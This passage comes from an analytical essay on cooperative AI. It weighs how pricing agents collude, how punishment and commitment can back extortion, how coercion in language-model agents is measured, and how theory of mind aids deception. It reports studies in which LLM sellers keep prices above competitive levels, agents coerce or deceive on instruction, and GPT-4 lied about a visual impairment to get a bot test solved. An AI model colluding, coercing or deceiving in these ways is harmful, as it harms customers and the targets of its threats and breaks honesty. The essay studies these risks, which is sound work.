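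It is harder to tell whether the market will build discerning listening, the skill that protects agents from self-serving lies. A company that sells shopping agents has an obvious reason to make them hard to fool. That reason weakens if the company also earns money from merchants through fees or advertising, which Wagman describes as a conflict of interest the user cannot see. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases at the wallet's launch, but Wagman expects business models to change.

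### When neglect misleads

An area may be neglected because work on it would not be useful. Critch's scores allow for this. In 2020 he rated agent foundations the most neglected of his ten areas, at 8, but gave it only 3 for helpfulness, partly because a better theory of how people decide could also help advertisers control public opinion. The joint call's test handles this problem better than a measure of neglect alone, because applicants have to explain why companies stay away. A good explanation is that every firm would rather someone else paid. If the only explanation is that nobody has thought of the idea, a funder should suspect that someone already has and lower the estimated benefit.

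Even useful tools may go unused without a company behind them. Commercial backing doesn't guarantee success either, as OpenAI shelved an earlier checkout feature in 2026 before launching its wallet, but a charity doesn't have a billion users to offer a product to. Outsiders can still make adoption more likely. Wagman recalls that card networks once made whichever party had not adopted chip technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave companies a strong reason to upgrade. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* suggests that governments pay for helpful capabilities, including AI that finds mutually beneficial trades or treaties, through grants, prizes or advance commitments to buy them.

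Critch saw a role for researchers here too. A company can more easily dismiss a demand for regulation as impossible when the necessary methods are ten years away than when somebody has already published them. On this view, a neglected safeguard can be worth building before anyone wants to buy it. This only works if a government or a powerful network eventually demands the safeguard, so adoption depends partly on politics.

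The remaining objection is that declining to fund dangerous capabilities hardly slows their development. Companies want agents that persuade, bargain and predict what people will do. These skills can help or harm others, and companies will pay for them whatever a foundation with 15 million dollars decides. Dafoe and colleagues hoped that when cooperative research also makes agents better at coercion, the harms would largely cancel out, because rivals would deter each other or take wealth back and forth, while gains in cooperation would add up. But the harms can cancel only if both sides improve, and a retailer's agent may be much better than its customer's.

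The objection holds for skills that companies already want, where refusing a grant changes about as little as making one. But a funder still has to consider the dangers of what it supports, because the formula applies to harm as well as benefit. With a yearly effect of −100 and the other numbers unchanged, speeding up a skill that companies would soon have shipped has an effect of −45, and speeding up one that would have waited five years has an effect of −100. A funder who looks for neglected work therefore has more reason than a company to ask how people could misuse it.

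## Robustness to misuse: collusion, punishment and coercive use

The third criterion is whether a capability still does more good than harm when the wrong party has it. That party may be a person who wants to rob or dominate others, or an AI system with goals its developers never intended. It may also be a group whose members treat each other well but harm outsiders. Such a group can do harm even if no member is malicious, so checks on individual users or systems can miss it.

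The effect also depends on how widely the capability spreads. If only one party has it, that party gains power over the rest. If everyone has it, they may restrain one another or fight.

### Cooperation that harms outsiders

Collusion is cooperation within a group that harms people outside it, and price-fixing is the standard example. Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma are two shops that cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. The shops still get 3 each if both cooperate, and repetition or binding promises still help them do so. The only difference is that customers now lose, and their losses do not appear in the table.

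The Cooperative AI Foundation tells students that there is no clear technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. The law does not supply one either. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski, 2025) quotes Judge Richard Posner's remark that the main US antitrust statute does not require sellers to compete and only forbids them to agree not to compete. Software may keep prices high without any agreement.

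Communication makes collusion easier. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set price floors, without any mention of collusion in their instructions. The earlier worked example of cheap talk counted only the two players' payoffs, so by that measure this channel would have been a benefit.

A group can also harm outsiders by excluding them. Papachristou and Yuan found that language models forming networks prefer links to models like themselves. If shopping agents chose trading partners that way, a shop that uses an unusual model could lose business even if no one threatened it.

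### Sellers that never talk to each other

The early evidence came from much simpler programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The sellers learned to charge well above the competitive price without communicating. When one undercut the others, they punished it for a limited time and then gradually raised prices again. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which made it doubtful that real firms' pricing programs would do the same.

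Language models need far less time. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four sellers, each run by the cheapest model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Lee told each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and gave it the unit cost (1), the permitted prices (0 to 5) and a table of the last 20 rounds with everyone's prices and its own sales and profit. The instructions did not mention coordination, and the models could not send messages. Apart from the table, their only memory was a short plan and a short insight they had written in the previous round. Lee ran each of eleven combinations of models 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50.

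If each of the four sellers sets its most profitable price given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round. If they price like a single monopolist, they charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each. A seller who drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so each has an incentive to undercut the others. The table shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured in six of the combinations.

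| Sellers in the market | Share of the monopoly gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Most Claude markets settled on one price within 15 rounds. The GPT figure is negative because prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both customers and sellers. Four of the 20 Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, every Gemini seller's opening price, and each firm in them earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Gemini and Claude agents wrote about cooperating or coordinating in about half their notes.

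Under Lee's formula for customers' benefit, raising the price from the competitive to the monopoly level costs customers 0.66 per round, while the four sellers together gain 0.48. A study that measured only the agents' welfare would therefore count the price increase as a success.

Whether this is collusion depends on the definition. Calvano and colleagues count high prices as collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment gives sellers a reason to keep prices high. After the first 30 rounds, Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers cut their price only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut them, so the high prices may have lasted because sellers rarely undercut one another. This distinction matters little to customers, but it is important to a regulator looking for punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues question the standard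 intuition that high prices require either threats or a seller that fails to maximise its own profit.

Other experiments suggest that the effect is fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two language-model sellers told to value future profit charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The excess fell to 10 percent when one of them cared only about immediate profit. With three patient sellers it rose to 36 percent, but with five it fell to 3 percent. Neither study used real customers, and the results vary too much between models to generalize about how language models set prices.

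### Punishment

Sanctioning means penalizing someone for what they have done. Norms depend on it, and the Foundation's course calls it crucial for sustainable cooperation, but extortionists also work by threatening to penalize people.

This example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma with the earlier payoffs. After both players have moved, a player who can punish may give up 1 point to take 3 from the other. In this example, each player believes the other's threat to punish defection, which depends on credible commitment.

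| Who can punish | Row | Column | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only Row, who cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Only Row, who defects | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both, and both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both, and both defect and punish | −3 | −3 | −6 |

When only Row can punish, Column does best by cooperating whatever Row does. If Row cooperates, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting. If Row defects, Column gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − 3 = −2 by defecting. Since Column can't punish Row, Row does best by defecting. Row then gets 5 and Column gets 0, less than the 1 Column got when nobody could punish. The sum of their payoffs still rises from 2 to 5, so Row's coercion would show up only in a record of the largest loss to any one party.

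If two agents can punish each other, each does best by cooperating, and neither has to carry out a punishment. But if they misread each other and carry out their threats, they end up much worse off than if neither could punish. Punishment is therefore safest when the punisher can also be punished and mistakes are rare. That favours fines under a shared rule over a private power to hurt people, though whoever administers the fines then needs oversight.

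### Shaping how others learn

Opponent shaping means acting to influence how another agent learns. Many agents do more of whatever has brought them high rewards, so one can steer them by changing which actions are rewarded. A result from game theory shows how this steering can become extortion.

Suppose Row and Column play the Prisoner's Dilemma over and over. Row bases each move on the previous round:

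- if both cooperated, Row cooperates with probability 11/13;
- if only Row cooperated, with probability 1/2;
- if only Column cooperated, with probability 7/26;
- if both defected, never.

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that rules of this kind can fix the relation between the players' long-run average payoffs, whatever Column does. With this rule,

Row's average − 1 = 3 × (Column's average − 1).

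If Column always defects, both players get 1. For every point Column gains above that, Row gains three. Column's best reply is to cooperate in every round, and an agent that learns from its own payoffs will tend to drift towards doing so. Row then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73. Even with its best reply, Column averages 1.91, much less than the 3 it would get from steady mutual cooperation.

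Replacing the factor of 3 with 1 makes the same method produce a strategy that teaches cooperation without extortion. One such strategy is tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. A learner facing it also does best by always cooperating, but both players then get a payoff of 3.

How widely the ability to extort spreads also matters. If both players use the extortionate rule, the two equations can both hold only when each player gets 1, so neither gains from the skill. Column can also resist by defecting forever. This lowers its own payoff by 0.91 per round and Row's by 2.73, which may persuade Row to relent if Row can learn too. The calculation also assumes a long game that Column cannot leave, and a customer who can go to other shops is harder to extort than a firm with one supplier.

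Both skills would be useful to a misaligned AI system. The Foundation argues in its course that such a system would be much more dangerous if it could influence others well, and advises great care in advancing any such ability until researchers are confident they can solve alignment.

### Measuring coercive capability

Applying the criterion to real systems requires measuring how well they can coerce. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) announced a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, for a project called "AI Coercive Capabilities: Concepts and Measurements". The project is meant to find practical ways to measure the abilities behind coercion, and to model the risks at different levels of those abilities. According to its summary, some of the same abilities, such as making commitments more credible, are essential for cooperation.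 Uppsala University's *International AI Governance* lists Dafoe as an adviser to the working group that Hatz leads.

Hatz also co-authored a study that attempts such a measurement, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It defines coercion as changing the incentives attached to a target's options by threatening and imposing costs, whereas persuasion changes what the target prefers by argument and deception gives the target false beliefs. An AI agent may not suffer, but it has tasks to finish and tools it depends on, so a threat can still give it a reason to comply.

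The method compares two sets of runs. In one, the researchers instruct an agent to coerce another and give it tools that can harm the target or a named person. In the other, the agent has no such instruction. The estimated effect is the difference in how often the agent gets its way. Other language models read the transcripts and flag runs in which the agent refused or used the wrong method.

In three settings where one agent reviewed another's requests, coercion raised approvals by about 6 percentage points across all runs, compared with 31 for deception. In a scheduling negotiation between equals, breakdowns in the talks largely offset the gains from coercion, as one would expect when the target can walk away.

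Agents instructed to coerce could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision, so part of any increase may come from having more chances. Counting only the runs in which the agent attempted coercion and followed its instructions raises the estimate from 6 points to 15. But agents that attempt coercion may differ from those that don't, and a further analysis by the researchers suggests that 15 points is too high.

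A model can also score low because it is reluctant to coerce, even if it is able to. Coercion was hard to elicit, and a model that refuses today may comply after retraining. Other tests measure models' tendencies rather than their abilities. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models tested chose more escalation when a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland was framed around coercion. One of them reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies, so monitoring for deception alone could miss it.

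A funder choosing between capabilities needs to know whether training that makes an agent better at sustaining cooperation also raises its coercion score, and by how much. The score by itself is of little use. Measuring coercive skill may also help people who want to build coercive agents, because they can use the test as a training target. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) acknowledged that it was still unclear how to make such measurements favour beneficial uses.

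### Practical rules and their limits

One proposed safeguard is to give many parties, rather than one, access to advanced AI. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that senior officials in an AI project or a government could seize power using exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in persuasion, strategy and cyberattack. It recommends that developers share frontier systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers. In the punishment example, shared access would give Column the same power as Row.

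Broad access also reaches more wrongdoers, and it protects people only if it reaches potential victims. Lee cites evidence that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did, so wider access among sellers left drivers worse off. Access can also be withdrawn. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts how Anthropic opened a programme for a model with frontier cybersecurity skills to European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, in June 2026, and how Europe then lost that access.

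Outside scrutiny is another safeguard, but an auditor who examines only the prompt and the underlying model could miss why prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager et al., 2026) found that the way a firm deploys a model can also determine whether they do. Agents that set a price every round from a raw record that included rivals' prices could keep prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that chose a set of price probabilities every 25 rounds, based on summaries, moved towards competitive prices.

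Openness can also help the colluders. In Keppo and colleagues' model, two sellers can sustain a high price only if both put enough weight on future profit. The weight each needs is at least

(D − C) / (D − C + *r*(C − N)),

where D is the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding, N the competitive profit and *r* the chance that the rival notices an undercut. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is one half if the rival always notices, which matches the earlier result for repeated play. If the rival notices only a quarter of the time, it rises to 0.8. The experiments agreed with the model: when one seller could not see the other's past prices, the excess over the competitive price fell from 22 to 7 percent. Regulators and customers should therefore see more than competitors do, but that is hard to arrange because competitors can read whatever the public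 can.

The last rule is to publish cautiously. Because publication is often irreversible, the Foundation's course advises researchers to consult safety-minded colleagues before pursuing or releasing work that might increase risk. But those colleagues may share the researcher's blind spots, and secrecy has its own risks. A team that keeps a new shaping method private prevents misuse only until somebody else finds it, and in the meantime the team and its employer have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Smith and colleagues published their code and data, which helps defenders test their own agents but also gives anyone else a working example of an agent set up to threaten.

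## Modelling other minds

An agent that wants to threaten, teach or bargain with another agent has to know something about it. Dafoe and colleagues call this capability understanding and put it first in their list of cooperative capabilities. Part of it is ordinary knowledge of the world, and the rest is modelling other agents, which means inferring what they believe, want and are likely to do. Psychologists call such modelling theory of mind.

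### Beliefs about beliefs

In a classic test of theory of mind, children hear about a boy called Maxi, who leaves some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The experimenter then asks where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. A child who points to the first cupboard understands that Maxi has a false belief. Children typically develop theory of mind between the ages of three and seven, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

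A first-order model represents what someone believes about the world, such as Maxi's belief about the chocolate. A second-order model represents what someone believes about a belief. Suppose Maxi secretly watched through the window as his mother moved the chocolate. He knows where it is, and he knows she thinks he doesn't. If he opens the first cupboard and looks disappointed, she will still think her hiding place is safe.

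The nesting can go further. In *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, Street (2024) counts "orders of intentionality", which include the thinker's own thought, so Maxi's second-order model has three orders. Street puts most people's limit at five, but Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that people can manage at least seven levels, so the limit may depend on how researchers test for it.

### A deal lost and recovered

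Modelling is useful when interests agree. Dafoe and colleagues imagine two researchers choosing problems to work on. One prefers a particular problem and would like company, while the other will work on anything as long as they do it together. If the second doesn't know what the first prefers, the two may end up working alone. Knowing this preference helps both.

Bargaining is harder because each side has reasons to hide the worst deal it would accept. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why rational states would ever fight. War causes losses on both sides, so there should normally be a settlement that both prefer. In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over 100 dollars. Either can start a fight, which costs each 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each,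 so both prefer any split that gives each more than 30.

If each party is certain that it would win, each values fighting at 80 dollars, and no split of 100 dollars can satisfy both. A party that puts its chance of winning at *p* will accept anything above 100*p* − 20 dollars, so overconfident parties can still settle if their two estimates add up to less than 1.4. They can reach a deal if each puts its chance of winning at 65 percent, but not at 75 percent.

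Fearon argued that ignorance alone cannot explain why parties fight, because they could tell each other what they know. But each would gain by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, so neither can trust what the other says. An agent skilled at modelling others can instead infer the other side's limits from its behaviour.

This example uses invented numbers to show what that skill is worth. Row and Column dispute 100 points. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all the points, but Row loses 20 whatever the outcome. A tough Column would lose 10 by fighting and a weak one 40, so fighting is worth 40 points on average to a tough Column and 10 to a weak one. Row makes a single offer, and Column accepts it if it is at least as good as fighting.

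If Row offers 40, both types accept and Row keeps 60. If Row offers 10, a weak Column accepts and Row keeps 90, but a tough Column fights and Row gets 30. Offering 10 is better for Row on average when the chance that Column is weak is above one half. The table shows the average results for two values of that chance, first when Row cannot tell the types apart and then when it can.

| Chance that Column is weak | Can Row tell? | Row | Column | Sum |
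|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No, so it offers 10 | 72 | 19 | 91 |
| 70% | Yes | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| 40% | No, so it offers 40 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 40% | Yes | 72 | 28 | 100 |

In the first pair of rows, better modelling prevents a fight in three disputes out of ten. Each fight would have destroyed 30 points, so the sum of payoffs rises by 9 on average, and Row gets all of it. In the second pair, a cautious Row was already avoiding fights, so better modelling only lets it cut its offer to a weak Column from 40 to 10. The sum never falls in this example, so measuring only social welfare would miss the weak Column's loss of 30 points.

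Column would do better if it could read Row too and had the right to make offers. If the two sides evenly split what they gain by not fighting, a weak Column would get 40 and a tough one 55. The benefit to the weaker party therefore depends on who has this skill and who controls the bargaining.

Modelling also helps a liar choose victims. Suppose a false claim earns a seller 10 when the buyer believes it and costs the seller 20 when the buyer sees through it, and half of all buyers are gullible. Lying to everyone loses an average of 5 per buyer, so the seller does better by being honest. But a seller who can tell gullible buyers from wary ones nine times out of ten, and lies only to those who seem gullible, gains an average of 7 per lie. Lying becomes profitable once the seller's guesses are right more than two-thirds of the time.

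### Street's warning

Street cites evidence that theory of mind can help or harm cooperation. Children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, and humans cooperate more than other primates, whose theory of mind is weaker. But studies of school bullying found that ringleaders were better at theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. In a simulated negotiation game by de Weerd and colleagues, agents that could reason at higher orders of intentionality scored higher, up to the fifth order.

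Street concluded that an assistant with such an advantage could be very useful to its owner and bad for everyone else. People without one would negotiate at a disadvantage, and governments or online scammers could use the same abilities to manipulate people. If language models went beyond five orders of theory of mind, people might be unable to follow their reasoning.

Street also warned about assistants that misread people. A user who complains about a boss may want help clarifying a project, but an assistant that takes the complaint as a wish to quit might send a resignation email. Even accurate readings go out of date, because moods and beliefs change quickly.

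### How well language models do on the tests

Language models have probably seen the Maxi story and its answer many times in training, so passing that test proves little. Kosinski tried to avoid the problem by having a research assistant, who did not know the hypothesis, write forty new false-belief tasks. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Ullman changed a detail in existing tasks. In one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks, but in the changed version it still answered as if the person held a false belief.

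Those models are now several generations old. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) cites a study in which language models matched adult humans on higher-order tasks. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) cites the same study, but also a position paper that calls the existing benchmarks "broken". The test in *Beyond Sally-Anne* uses Schelling points, which are choices that people converge on without talking to each other. To find one, an agent has to act on what it thinks the others know, whereas the Maxi test only requires it to answer a question.

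A model that can correctly answer questions about another agent's mental state may not act well on that understanding, which matters for cooperation. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) is named for this problem, and *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) draws a similar distinction for negotiation. For example, a model might correctly state that the seller is desperate and still make a poor offer. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, concluded that models can match humans on particular tasks but that their ability remains limited and easily disrupted. Test scores may therefore overstate both the help and the harm that a model's theory of mind can do in practice.

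### Do better modellers cooperate more?

Skill at predicting others does not seem to determine whether a model cooperates with them. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models on several strategic games, including the beauty contest. In this game, each player usually picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects others to choose at random expects an average of 50 and picks 33. A player who expects others to reason that way picks 22, and each further step brings the choice closer to 0. People typically start at around 37. Frontier models reasoned through several steps and also came close to the theoretical optimum in auctions and guessing games.

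In the same study, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did. This suggests that training shapes a model's willingness to cooperate largely independently of its strategic skill. The evidence is limited, though, because the models differ in many ways and the study did not vary skill at modelling others while holding the rest fixed.

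Generous players can lose out when others are less generous. The study also used the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of a sum and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the whole. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 percent. Two such players always reach a deal but leave at least 18 percent unclaimed, and a more demanding opponent can take most of what one of them leaves. OpenAI's newest models demanded more than Anthropic's.

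*CoopEval* (2026) tested six such language models in repeated encounters across four social dilemmas. The models understood the games well enough to see that defecting would raise their own payoffs. With no mechanism to support cooperation, their stated reasons almost never mentioned trust or social welfare. As the mix of models adapted, the more cooperative ones, such as GPT-4o, disappeared and everyone's payoffs fell.

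Deeper reasoning can even undo cooperation that already exists. Suppose two players know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so both defect. Once both expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and so on back to the first. With the earlier payoffs, each player gets 10 in total instead of 30. Each step back requires one more level of knowing what the other knows. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if the players' mutual knowledge stops short of ten levels, the argument cannot reach back to the first round. They also cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common pool when they had to decide quickly.

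*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested language-model agents in bargaining where the seller did not know the buyer's type. It compared how often the agents agreed, how many rounds they took and what share of the possible gains they achieved with a mathematical benchmark for rational bargainers. More capable models achieved more of the possible gains and were less likely to sign contracts that left them worse off than no deal. That fits the first half of the bargaining table, in which reading the other side better prevents breakdown. But overall capability includes arithmetic and patience as well as theory of mind, and the result cannot show how much each contributed.

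*TERMS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the skill. Its buyer cannot see the seller's lowest acceptable price or urgency and has to infer them from the seller's offers, timing and messages. The buyer is told to treat a first offer as noisy evidence and warned that large early concessions "invite exploitation". An agent that follows this advice well will make more deals and also know how hard it can push, but a benchmark that counted only completed deals would not measure whether it knows how hard to push.

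Evidence linking theory of mind to deception is mostly indirect. Street cites the case in which GPT-4 claimed to have a visual impairment to persuade a person to solve an online test meant to keep out bots. The claim worked because it gave the person an innocent explanation for the request. The experiments by Smith and colleagues did not measure how well the deceiving agents understood their targets. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) addresses the related ability of planting beliefs through plans and actions instead of conversation, as Maxi did when he opened the empty cupboard.

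### Why proponents hesitate to promote it

The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that understanding other agents can improve deception and manipulation as well as cooperation. Its course assigns Street's paper and uses theory of mind as a main example of a dual-use capability. General skill at modelling others therefore does not clearly meet the standard of asymmetric benefit, and the bargaining example suggests that its effect depends on the situation.

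Theory of mind also seems to improve without special effort. Despite mixed results, Street saw a strong signal that models do better on theory-of-mind tests as they get larger and developers fine-tune them further. Text is full of people misunderstanding, persuading and lying to each other, so a model that learns to predict text will learn something about beliefs. A grant to improve theory of mind might therefore add little to what the next generation of models would have anyway.

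Companies have strong reasons to pay for any skill at modelling other minds that does not come free. In Street's example, a user who asks for help with a tax return may want an adviser, help with the form or an explanation of how filing works, and an assistant that guesses correctly is a better product. Tutors, customer-service agents and advertisers need similar skills. In *Cooperative AI*, an EA Forum post, a member of the Foundation's staff acknowledged that understanding, communication and commitment are potentially dangerous capabilities but thought that others were developing them anyway. The staff member saw the field's job as studying and steering these capabilities more than advancing them.

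### The case for promoting it anyway

The other cooperative capabilities depend on modelling other minds. A speaker has to know what the listener already knows, or the message will be useless. Following a norm often requires knowing what others expect, and judging a breach requires knowing whether it was deliberate. Spotting a lie means asking what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and why. Funders who refused to support any research on modelling others would therefore also exclude research on discerning listening, which seems more likely than most skills to favour cooperation.

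Weak modelling of other agents also does harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that private information can lead to miscoordination, deception and conflict. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* cites findings that language models often cooperate in repeated social dilemmas but struggle in coordination tasks, where players must predict each other's choices. In Fearon's example, two parties destroy 40 of 100 dollars because each overestimates its chances against the other.

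It is unclear how much conflict better modelling would prevent. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, better information might make fights rarer without ruling out a fight in any particular dispute. Opponents also adapt. Once Row bases its offers on how tough Column looks, a weak Column has a reason to act tough, which makes Row's assessments less reliable.

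In the bargaining example, better modelling raised welfare when Row would otherwise have gambled on a low offer, but only moved points from Column to Row when Row would have been cautious. The case for funding this skill is therefore strongest where misjudgement regularly causes damaging breakdowns and both sides would have the skill, as when two governments get equally good advice on each other's intentions. It is much weaker for a retailer's agent that models thousands of customers who cannot model it.

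Another option is to support only the defensive part of the skill, though training may make the parts hard to separate. A commenter on the staff member's post suggested that good instincts about who is lying could help AI systems form peaceful coalitions. But the commenter also noted that agents would probably learn these instincts by training alongside deceptive and reckless agents, and wondered whether it was wise to create such agents. Mahmud and colleagues found that good senders were often poor receivers, which gives some hope that the two parts can be separated.

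### Reading others and being readable

Making oneself easy to understand is a different ability from understanding others, although both make behaviour easier to predict. Row can read Column without Column's consent and can use what it learns against Column. An agent that makes itself easy to read lets others learn its intentions without having to study it, and gains no new power to exploit them. Dafoe and colleagues note that tit for tat has this property. Its rule is so clear that other players can work out how it will respond and see that they will benefit from cooperating with it.

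Being readable has its own risks, so voluntary disclosure needs separate treatment. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe described an agent that wants to tell another what matters to it but doesn't know whether the other will use the information against it. It has to share enough to find a deal without exposing too much. A tough Column would want to prove that it is tough, because Row would then offer it 40, but a weak Column that revealed its weakness would get only 10.

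## Credible commitment

A weak Column can get more than 10 points even if Row knows it is weak. Before Row makes an offer, Column can bind itself to fight unless it gets at least 69 of the 100 points. Fighting is worth only 30 to Row, so if Row believes the commitment, it does best to offer 69 and keep 31. But if Row has already bound itself to offer no more than 10, they fight and destroy 60 points.

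Commitment is not clearly safer to promote than the ability to model others, because it can back threats as well as promises. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course uses commitment as its first example of a dual-use capability, ahead of theory of mind. The only kind of commitment that Dafoe and colleagues suspected might favour cooperation is the kind that takes effect when all parties agree to it. Each kind should therefore be assessed separately.

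### Kinds of commitment

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments by whether they need other people's consent and whether they depend on what others do. Some of the examples in the table are theirs.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | A large firm adopts a technical standard and can't easily switch | An agent binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other does |
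| **Multilateral** | Neighbours jointly and irrevocably give up the right to build on a field | A contract under which a buyer must pay if the seller delivers |

Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because any action that is hard to reverse can serve as one. Unilateral conditional commitments are harder, since the agent has to bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues think most conditional commitments in society are multilateral, but the boundary is blurred because separate promises can work like one joint agreement. For example, American states that join the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact each promise to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, provided enough other states do the same.

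A commitment device can be soft, such as a penalty for breaking one's word, or hard, such as burning the boats so that an army can't retreat. Dafoe and colleagues list four classes of device that depend on other people or on technology. An agent can stake its reputation, delegate the decision to a trusted third party, sign a contract, or rely on hardware and cryptography that enforce the commitment automatically. Smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of an agreement, belong to the last class.

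All of these commitment methods can fail. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that legal contracts leave things out and cost money to enforce, and that reputation works only if others monitor conduct accurately and the players are patient. An agent may also change its code after others have inspected it. The examples below assume that a commitment holds and that the other side can check it.

### A promise and a threat

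The table shows what happens in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma when Row alone can make a commitment and Column sees it before choosing.

| Row's commitment | Column's best reply | Row | Column | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate if and only if Column does | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| If Column cooperates, cooperate with probability 40%; otherwise defect | Cooperate | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |

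The earlier conditional promise raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3, but a selfish Row would prefer to promise only a 40 percent chance of cooperating if Column cooperates. Column then gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and Row gets 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. This is still a Pareto improvement over having no commitment, but Row gets almost all of the gain.

In an invented threat game, a threatener demands 2 points from a target. If the target gives in, the threatener gains 2 and the target loses 2. If the target refuses, the threatener can walk away, leaving both with 0, or carry out the threat, in which case the threatener loses 1 and the target loses 5.

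| Who has made a commitment | Result | Threatener | Target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The target refuses and the threatener walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the threatener, to punish refusal | The target pays | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Only the target, to refuse | The threatener walks away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | The threatener carries out the threat | −1 | −5 | −6 |

Without commitment, the threat isn't credible, because after a refusal the threatener would rather get 0 than −1. Commitment makes the threat credible, and the target then prefers losing 2 to losing 5. If the target can commit to refusing first and the threatener knows it, the threat becomes pointless. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, they get the worst result in the table.

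A target's commitment protects it only if the threatener finds out before making the threat. Suppose half of all targets have bound themselves to refuse, but threateners can't tell which ones. If a threatener gains 2 points when a target gives in and loses 1 when it refuses, a threat gains 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points on average. Threateners therefore keep making threats, and each threat destroys 3 points on average. Threateners lose on average only when more than two-thirds of targets have committed.

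Commitment can raise the sum of payoffs by as much as 4 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the threat game it never raises the sum and can lower it by 6. If every case were either a fair deal or a clash of commitments, commitment would raise the sum on average as long as clashes made up less than 40 percent of cases. This calculation leaves out the successful extortion in the second row, which doesn't change the sum.

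### Programs that read each other

If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma say "I will cooperate if and only if you do", they keep their word if both cooperate, but also if both defect. The promises refer to each other and don't determine what happens.

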